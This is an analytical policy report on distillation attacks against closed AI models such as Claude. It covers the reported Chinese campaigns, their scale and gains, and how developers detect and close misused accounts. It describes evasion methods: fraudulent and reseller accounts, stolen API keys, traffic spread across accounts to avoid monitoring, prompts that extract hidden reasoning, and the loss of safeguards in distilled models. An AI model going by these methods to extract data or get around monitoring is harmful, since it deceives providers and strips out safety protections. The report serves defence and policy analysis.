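# Targeted responses to distillation attacks on AI models: account controls, antitrust safe harbours and government technical support

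## What distillation is and why access to the model is the point of control

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model perform nearly as well as a large one. By April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported that Chinese companies were collecting their models' outputs in bulk to train competing models, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. The campaigns relied on deceptive accounts, and the developers call them distillation attacks. US officials also use the term "adversarial distillation".

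The dispute is about closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which are available only through their providers' services. Customers type into a chat page, or their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider decides who gets an answer. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, such as those in the Qwen and Llama families, and inspect everything it computes without needing an account.

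### From probabilities to text

Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), described the original form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their method uses the fact that a trained classifier gives some probability to every possible answer, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being mistaken for a carrot. A student model that learns all of the teacher model's probabilities therefore learns something about which things resemble each other, which it would not learn from the correct label alone.

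Many of these probabilities are very small, so Hinton and colleagues first made them more even. A network computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and converts it into a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). The temperature *T* is normally 1, and raising it increases the small probabilities enough to affect the training.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the student has a list of probabilities to match at every position. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

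$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_t \sum_w q(w \mid c_t)\,\log p(w \mid c_t)$$

Here *c*ₜ is the text before position *t*, and *w* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The teacher assigns token *w* the probability *q*, and the student assigns it *p*. The sum is smallest when *p* and *q* are equal for every token at every position.

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. After one correction for how rarely it predicted 3, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test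 set.

Customers of a closed model usually cannot do this, because they do not receive *q*. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude give customers only text (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SODA*), so the distiller knows only which token *y*ₜ the teacher wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), shows that the written token then gets a probability of 1 and all the others get 0, which reduces the inner sum to a single term.

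$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid c_t)$$

This is the same fine-tuning a developer would do on text written by people. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher model, had it translate the training sentences, and trained a student model on those translations as if they were the reference answers.

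Text carries less information per example than probabilities do. Suppose a teacher, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.07. A student that matches probabilities gets both numbers, while a student that trains on text sees one word. But each reply is sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so over many replies the text formula averages out to the probability formula at a temperature of 1. A distiller can therefore at least partly make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more replies. The Frontier Model Forum is a body through which large AI developers share safety and security information. Its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* names the number of outputs obtained and the computing power available for training as factors that determine how capable the student becomes.

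A student model can learn a lot from the teacher's text alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained an open-weight Qwen model with 14 billion parameters using only GPT-5-Chat's replies. Alongside the student, they trained a second network to tell the student's replies from the teacher's, and they rewarded the student when that network classified its replies as the teacher's. The student became comparable to GPT-5-Chat on an automatic evaluation of chat replies. Chen and colleagues later trained the student to prefer the teacher's reply to its own earlier one, which matched or beat the first method in 15 of 16 comparisons and took about a tenth of the training time.

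These results measure chat quality, as graded by another AI model, and do not show that a 14-billion-parameter model acquired everything GPT-5 could do. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work in which student models picked up a teacher's style but lagged behind on facts, and other work in which small students learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long chains. The teacher's weights, the numbers that make up the model, never leave the provider. Toner writes that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of developing a model, mostly by supplying training data, but cannot copy a whole model.

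### What a closed model gives its customers

A distiller can make use of several kinds of output, and a closed model's ordinary customers can see most of them:

- Answers. Every customer gets these. Pairs of prompts and answers are exactly what the text formula needs.
- Verdicts. The student attempts a task and the teacher scores the attempt or ranks it against others. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, the teacher's scores can serve as the reward. Any customer can ask for a grade, since a grade is only another answer.
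- Critiques. The distiller submits a piece of reasoning and asks for corrections. These are visible too.
- Reasoning traces, meaning the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Developers usually hide the full version, according to the Frontier Model Forum.
- Token probabilities, the *q* of the original method. Chen and colleagues describe these as out of reach for GPT-5 and Claude.

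Distillers try to obtain a model's reasoning even when it is hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. The resulting reconstruction may differ from the hidden reasoning, but it is still usable training data. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning or token probabilities, and that they receive the same kind of output a legitimate user could get.

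Providers cannot simply stop supplying answers and verdicts, because these are the product they sell. They also cannot see the training, which takes place later on the distiller's own computers. That leaves them one obvious place to intervene, which is the account that sends the requests.

### Distillation as ordinary practice

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Toner told the senators that Google makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil the big companies' models for research. In the post that accused three Chinese laboratories, Anthropic also called distillation a widely used and legitimate method and said that leading developers routinely apply it to their own models. Sokhansanj quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, calling legitimate distillation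 a "vital part" of creating open models.

Rival AI companies also distill each other's models. The best-known evidence is Elon Musk's testimony on April 30, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether Musk's AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology. "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," he replied, and he said that xAI had "partly" done so, according to press reports that TechRound collected. He also testified that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Musk had an interest in making distillation sound normal, and one witness's testimony can't establish how common it is, but he was making an admission against his own company. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also described the practice as common, though less and less accepted.

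The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised only when it happens inside one company or when an open model's licence permits it. Much of the distillation that people do openly falls in a grey area between these authorised cases and attacks. This may include the academic work that Toner describes as largely accepted so long as nobody builds a commercial competitor with it.

### What the critics object to

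Critics of the Chinese campaigns make four complaints, and they usually make them together.

One complaint is false identity. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) to some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many of the requests came through proxy resellers, which pass on requests and hide who sent them. Another complaint is evasion. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and when it closed one account in a reseller's network, a new one replaced it. A third is breach of contract. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the terms of most commercial APIs forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. A fourth is scale. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looked harmless by itself and became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of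 thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

These complaints differ in how well they separate an attack from normal business. A breach of terms is weak evidence of an attack, because a ban on training competitors applies equally to companies in California and Beijing. Scale is better evidence, but a large honest customer may also send millions of requests. False identities and ban evasion come closest to identifying the conduct that almost everyone condemns. They are still imperfect signs of distillation, because Anthropic found resellers mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

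The US government distinguishes legitimate distillation from abuse in much the same way. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios, in a memo of April 23, 2026, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to escape detection and of "jailbreaking" models, or using prompts that get around their restrictions. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the campaigns. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies stressed that distillation itself is a legitimate technique and identified the abuse as coordinated extraction, misused accounts, proxies and efforts to bypass providers' controls.

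### Rules on outputs and rules on access

Lawmakers can respond in two ways. They can restrict what anyone may do with a model's outputs, for example by giving the developer a property right in them or by treating unauthorised distillation as theft (it is doubtful that existing law already does this). Or they can leave distillation lawful and act against people who use deception or stealth to get access to the service.

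A rule on outputs covers more cases than a rule on access, which might miss a company that never opened an account but bought a collection of Claude's answers from someone else. It would also suit people who worry mainly about safety. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards against uses such as weapons development. That danger would be the same if the distiller had given its real name.

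Such a rule would restrict everyone who learns from model outputs, including university researchers and small developers of open models. Sokhansanj thinks it would mainly serve the commercial interests of the largest AI companies. Those companies trained their own models on what he calls "the commons of human knowledge", and he objects to letting them stop others from learning from those models. He is open to stronger measures if research shows that distillation meaningfully spreads dangerous capabilities.

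Rules on access are narrower, and Toner argues that better monitoring and sharing of threat information can also help against other misuse of commercial services, such as scams and cyberattacks. She would avoid measures that work only against distillation, because nobody outside the companies knows how much it matters to Chinese progress and such measures could draw effort away from worse threats. But many of the steps a provider might take against distillers would also flag legitimate customers, and a distiller who used real names, stayed within the permitted regions and kept the volume low might never trigger them.

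Three tools can help control access to a model. A developer can search its traffic and account records for signs of a distillation campaign and close the accounts involved. An antitrust safe harbour would let rival developers share what they find without liability under competition law, provided they meet stated conditions. Government can add technical support by sharing intelligence about the attackers, testing the models they build, and helping to bring cases against them.

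## What the reported campaigns did and how much they gained

How much these tools could achieve depends on how large the campaigns were and how much the distillers gained from them. Anthropic and the US government have published a good deal about the campaigns' size but much less about the gains, which are also harder to measure.

### The counts

Three Chinese companies made the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic disclosed on February 23, 2026. MiniMax made more than 13 million, Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek more than 150,000. They mostly targeted coding, the use of software tools, and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric and suggest harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these alternatives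 to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while the company was still collecting outputs. It saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic named a fourth company, Alibaba, in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese laboratories. It reports more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. The two Alibaba counts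 overlap by about five weeks, so they cannot be added together.

The table gives Anthropic's counts from February and September, all of them minimums. The last column shows the daily average for each September count, taking May to July as 92 days.

| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
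| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | – |

DeepSeek's figure changed the most. In February, Anthropic disclosed 150,000 exchanges without saying when they took place. It counted 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

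The number of exchanges could be very different from the number of training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, and says that Zhipu used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems as well as to generate training data. Agentic work also inflates the count, because a program may send a new request after every step of a single task. On the other hand, Anthropic's counts leave out traffic that it didn't detect or couldn't trace to a company, and any traffic to models other than Claude.

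Toner also cites a 2026 letter from OpenAI to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and a threat report that Google published the same year. Both companies, like Anthropic, concluded that the distillers had broken their terms of service. Before the September report came out, she described Anthropic's February post as the most detailed of the three disclosures.

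The US government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory of September 8 from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the companies distilled versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, a wider list of models than Anthropic's.

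Z.AI is the name Zhipu uses outside China, so all of the agencies' six companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six. The advisory gives more detail about which models the companies were building. For example, MiniMax allegedly distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model, and StepFun used Claude and GPT models for the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4.

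### Routes to the models

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe several ways that companies get access to the models. A company can open accounts directly with the model's developer, or it can use a cloud platform or an aggregator, which gives access to many developers' models over one connection. The agencies say that aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. Companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. And they use proxy resellers, the "transfer stations", to get around the American companies' geographic restrictions.

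The resellers depend on defrauding third parties as well as the developer. According to Anthropic, they open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies or individuals.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the same reseller networks evidently served several competing laboratories.

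They also serve customers who aren't distilling anything. The same Anthropic report describes a Chinese app studio that ran a network of more than 20 dating apps, in which Claude played most of the people users thought they were meeting. The studio got its access through Chinese resellers and generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, none of them for distillation. That is nearly six times the number of requests Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi over 20 days. Heavy traffic from a reseller therefore shows that somebody is evading the rules, but not why. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, makes the similar point that a relay's presence does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling.

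Some laboratories obtained Claude's outputs without their own accounts. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. These were conversations that people had with Claude through an intermediary, which logged and sold them. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to harvest conversations. That inference is reasonable, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its Chinese customers can easily get them elsewhere.

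The laboratories also gathered material from their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of these conversations for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users who reached its models through coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract more sessions from developers abroad.

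This gave the distillers real users' tasks, which are harder to invent than textbook questions. It also exposed those users' information to an American company without their knowledge. One person, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study a single individual's movements, and thought that Kimi was doing the analysis. Requests that DeepSeek relayed contained working credentials for a Russian government database. The conversations also contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of more ordinary users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Many had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

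Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining hidden reasoning. Anthropic reported in September that both Moonshot and DeepSeek had got around its controls and recovered reasoning from Claude Opus that customers would normally see only in summary, if at all. If this is right, these laboratories had better training material than an ordinary customer could collect. The report also weakens one of Sokhansanj's reasons for doubting that distillation takes trade secrets, since he had said that the case would be different if distillers could get full non-public reasoning.

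### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" by matching network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with the company's published product plans.

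These are sensible kinds of evidence, and a match with named employees is strong evidence if accurate. But Anthropic has described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the result, though they can judge the method. Anthropic has a clear reason to withhold the records, since distillers could use them to learn how they were detected.

The use of resellers makes the exact counts less certain than the companies' identities. When one pool of accounts carries requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and unrelated customers, Anthropic has to decide which company sent each request. Some will be easy to attribute, such as a request that a Kimi customer addressed to Kimi, but others may contain nothing that identifies the company. SCSP treats all of Anthropic's figures as allegations by the provider. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges combines the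 February and June disclosures, so it is not an independent measurement.

Anthropic also has interests in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argued in its February post that distillation attacks strengthened the case for export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. The joint advisory supports the main accusation but may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its technical findings with the authorities. The agencies' pages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list teacher models and the skills the companies sought, but do not give request counts or explain how the agencies identified the teachers.

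China's public replies have mostly attacked the accusers' motives. PC Gamer reported that in April the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander". After the June letter, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article said that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment, and it quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that distillation was common across the industry. Tian used to be dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He is right that distillation is common, as Musk's testimony about xAI confirms, but that does not address the charge about false accounts.

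Toner, who has no stake in any of these companies' sales, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models. That seems right, and the evidence has grown since, though it is weaker on which American models were used to train which Chinese ones.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek shows the problem, because its dates do not fit together. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train its R1 and V3 models. V3 first came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve teachers came out later than that:

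- Claude 3.7 in February 2025
- the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4, in the spring
- Grok 4 in July
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September

The last three also came out after the period in which DeepSeek is supposed to have distilled them, unless "mid-2025" lasts until October.

The later teachers could have contributed to updated models, since DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 towards the end of the year. But most of the listed teachers came too late for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous and which the agencies identify by its release in early 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the smaller GPT-4 models were available in time.

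The agencies' list for Moonshot also has oddities. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models on it. One is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anybody download and use, so Moonshot would not have needed to deceive anyone to distil it. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same Google model under its official name and its nickname. These oddities don't show that the agencies are wrong about the campaigns, but the list looks like a collection of every American model name that turned up in an investigation, which would make it poor evidence of which models were used to train Moonshot's.

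### How much the American lead shrank, and why

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it. They say they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale does show that the companies expected a benefit, since Alibaba would hardly have maintained thousands of fraudulent accounts, and replaced them after a ban, for something it considered useless. But we can't infer from a company's effort how much of the finished model's ability came from distillation, especially when some of the traffic was for customer service and ordinary engineering.

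The agencies also say that distillation makes development faster and cheaper, and they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, so the omission matters only to the extent that DeepSeek had distilled American models by December 2024. Most of the teacher models on the agencies' list did not exist then.

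Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation attacks had helped to narrow the US lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. That is a loss of roughly 8 to 12 months, but the estimate does not separate the effect of distillation from other causes. The estimate may still be right, but Meserole speaks for the large American developers, who want more freedom to cooperate against the attacks, and the article comes from advocates of the antitrust exemption who drafted an earlier proposal for one.

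The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller change. It estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, according to Just Security. Both ranges include 6 to 7 months, so the gap may not have changed. The institute also compared closed models with open-weight ones, while Meserole compared American models with foreign ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparisons are related, but neither isolates the effect of distillation.

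SCSP measured the gap over a longer period, comparing the best American and best Chinese models at six points in time. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks. The American model led by about 26 points in September 2023. By January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the lead had shrunk to about 3 points (roughly 142 to 139). It had grown again to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

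SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own engineering progress from the effects of distillation. Its data are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which distillation narrowed the gap. Nearly all of the narrowing happened before January 2025, while the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", and every campaign that Anthropic has both counted and dated was in 2026. The gap widened during 2025, when the agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling American models.

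Distillation may still have helped these companies. Large campaigns before late 2024 may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the gap might have widened much more in 2025. SCSP read its values approximately from a chart, so a difference of a point or two means little. Determining whether distillation helped would require knowing how good the companies' models would have been without the outputs, which a chart of finished models cannot show.

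There are also many other possible causes, and Toner told the senators that several of them, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much as distillation. She said that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that American companies have lost secrets in other ways. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. A Google employee, Linwei Ding, copied large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. Shortly before she testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. She did not say that all of this had reached Chinese AI companies, but such losses could narrow the gap without showing up in Claude's traffic.

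Toner judged in April that distillation gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so closely. The public total for Claude was then 16 million exchanges. The September counts add up to about 190 million, more than ten times as many, so she might put the benefit higher today. Her point that distillation cannot copy a whole model does not depend on the count, because a company still needs chips, algorithms and people to use the outputs.

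Sokhansanj based a more specific doubt on DeepSeek, which had made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax in the February figures yet was among China's strongest developers. He suggested that it might only have been doing what every AI company does. The 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 mean that this no longer describes DeepSeek's conduct, but they cannot explain its earlier success with a model released in January 2025. The February comparison was also weaker than it looked, because it covered only Claude, and DeepSeek could have trained on the outputs of other models such as GPT-4o.

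### Kimi K3

The most direct claim about a particular model is that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has said this, and the agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3. If the claim is true, K3 would be the best available evidence that distillation can have a large effect, because it scored within 5 index points of Claude Fable 5.

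It is hard to check, though. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot describes traffic that went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and does not mention Fable. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says that just one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It does not name the company there, but the only attempt to distil Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The government may have its own information, or may have learned of activity that Anthropic chose not to publish. Even if Moonshot used Fable's outputs, K3's score also reflects everything else that went into the model, including what Moonshot had learned from building its predecessors.

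In his April memo, Axios reported, Kratsios called distillation a "fragile" foundation and wrote that companies relying on it should have "little confidence" in their models' integrity and reliability. He expected their position to worsen as detection improved. The memo is compatible with his statement about K3, since a model could do well on benchmarks but be unreliable in use, or a company could get one good model from distillation and then lose its access. But the administration cannot treat K3's scores as proof of what distillation achieves and also assume that distilled models are unsound.

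### What a given number of exchanges buys

An experiment could answer the question that comparisons between countries leave open. Researchers would train several copies of one base model in the same way, but give each copy a different number of exchanges from the teacher, and give one copy none. Any difference in test results would then come from the exchanges. The work described in the previous section, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, shows that a student can improve a great deal from text alone, but it measured the quality of chat replies, while these campaigns mostly sought coding and agentic skills.

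Anthropic says it has done research of this kind and found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had harvested. Its September report does not give the student models, the number of exchanges, the tests or the size of the improvement. The finding is plausible, and Anthropic is better placed than anyone to study distillation from Claude, but without those details we cannot work out how much Alibaba gained from the 151 million exchanges.

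The missing number matters for the choice of policy. If most of the gain comes from the first million good exchanges, closing accounts after 20 million would achieve little, and developers would need to catch campaigns within days. If the gain keeps growing with every further million, even slow detection would be worthwhile. Anthropic's finding that a smaller number of exchanges is enough for a significant gain points towards the first possibility. But Alibaba kept collecting an average of more than 1.5 million exchanges a day, which suggests that it thought more data would help. New teacher models also make old data less valuable, as MiniMax's rapid move to the latest Claude model shows, so a distiller that loses access for a few months may lose something even if it already has plenty of data.

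Anthropic's release of Fable offers a little evidence that a developer can reduce what distillers get. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's work on cybersecurity problems before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards in that area got in the way. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered their safeguards weaker.

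### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic has become more certain that distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards. In February it said the safeguards were unlikely to survive distillation, and by September it said they "do not transfer". It also reported that distilling a frontier model can contribute to dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic's explanation is that the student model picks up general reasoning ability, which it can apply to any subject.

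If that last result is correct, a developer could not prevent the spread of dangerous abilities just by refusing to answer dangerous questions, because a collection of harmless programming tasks would also carry some of the risk. Anthropic gives no method or data for this finding either, and every AI company is also trying to build general reasoning ability by other means.

The claim about safeguards is easier to assess because we can see how they would be lost. Some of Claude's protections are separate programs that check requests and answers on Anthropic's servers, so a student model trained on the answers does not receive them. Other protections are trained behaviours of the model itself, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A student could learn these if its training data contained enough refusals, but data selected for coding and tool use would contain few refusals. Just Security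 describes the result more cautiously than Anthropic does, saying that internal safeguards "do not reliably accompany" the capabilities.

The student model's developer can also add its own safeguards, which may differ from those of the original model. DeepSeek's requests for harmless alternatives to political questions suggest that it was using Claude to help train restrictions, though these served Chinese government censorship rather than protecting the public.

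Much of the danger comes after training, because most of the companies in these reports release open-weight models. Anybody who downloads one can run it without external monitoring and cheaply train away its refusals. The same would be true of an open-weight model whose developer had never used Claude. Distillation adds to the danger to the extent that it makes such a model more capable or available sooner, and it is still unclear how much the outputs helped.

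Sokhansanj has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing office, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether it passes on safeguards or removes them. He also wants CAISI to find out whether existing open-weight models would give an attacker the same help. This last comparison matters most for safety, because if an attacker can already get equivalent help from a model that anyone can download, stopping the next distillation campaign would do more for Anthropic's business than for public security.

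## How a developer finds and closes misused accounts

Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation by October 2026, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Nearly all the work is in deciding which accounts to close. A developer can check customers when they sign up, watch how they use the model, look for connected accounts, and have staff examine any suspicious accounts. Its mistakes hurt honest customers, so they need a way to appeal.

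### Checks at sign-up

A new customer usually gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and their network address suggests which country they are connecting from. A business may have to show its registration and name its owners, and some customers must send a photo of an identity document. The developer can use this information to open the account, refuse it, or open it with low limits until the customer has built up a record.

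These checks work poorly against stolen cards and identities, because these belong to real people. Location is also unreliable. Anthropic reported in September that most of the accounts Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a block on Chinese network addresses would have missed them. A company's registration also does not always reveal who controls it. The shell company that Anthropic believes MiniMax set up as a reseller has no obvious links to MiniMax.

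Someone with a stolen API key can avoid sign-up checks. The key is a secret code that a program sends with each request, so anyone who holds it looks like the customer it belongs to. In a hacking case from the same Anthropic report, criminals used a key stolen from a legitimate corporate customer for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Stricter checks burden some applicants more than others. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. Honest applicants who use these routes also have the least paperwork. A start-up may be two people with a month-old bank account, without a large company's legal department and years of financial records. If verification takes weeks, the start-up loses time that its established competitors do not.

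Anthropic's systems can require identity documents when they detect signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail the check. OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID in April 2025 before giving them API access to some of its most advanced models. Because Anthropic checks only suspicious accounts, most of its customers never have to show identity documents. But the policy is harsh on people in unsupported countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. A student in Tehran who uses Claude for homework would fail the check even if she proved she was honest, because her location breaks the rules.

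### Watching how accounts are used

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers monitor how much an account uses relative to its subscription price, whether a new account goes straight to maximum use, and whether its throughput is on the scale of a large enterprise.

Subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, which is profitable because most subscribers use much less than they could. Suppose someone pays $200 a month and gets answers that would have cost $3,000 through the API. That ratio of 15 to 1 could come from a team of engineers sharing a login, which is the sort of saving the agencies say distillers want, or from one programmer who uses the service heavily. A company can also lower the ratio on each account by spreading its use across more subscriptions. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*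 (2026) reports that the advisory singles out StepFun for balancing its sessions across a pool of employee accounts.

New customers tend to start with a few tests and increase their use as they build something. A replacement account in a reseller's pool takes over work that is already running, so it may reach its limit within minutes. The account of a company that has just moved a finished product over from a competitor's model looks the same, and a developer would be especially reluctant to suspend that customer.

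Enterprise-scale throughput means that an account registered to a person or small firm sends as many requests per minute as a large company would. This signal has probably weakened as agents have improved, since one programmer can now leave several running overnight.

None of these signals shows what the customer does with the answers, so they are better used to choose which accounts to review than to decide which to ban. The developer can also respond to them with milder measures, such as lowering the rate limit or asking for identification.

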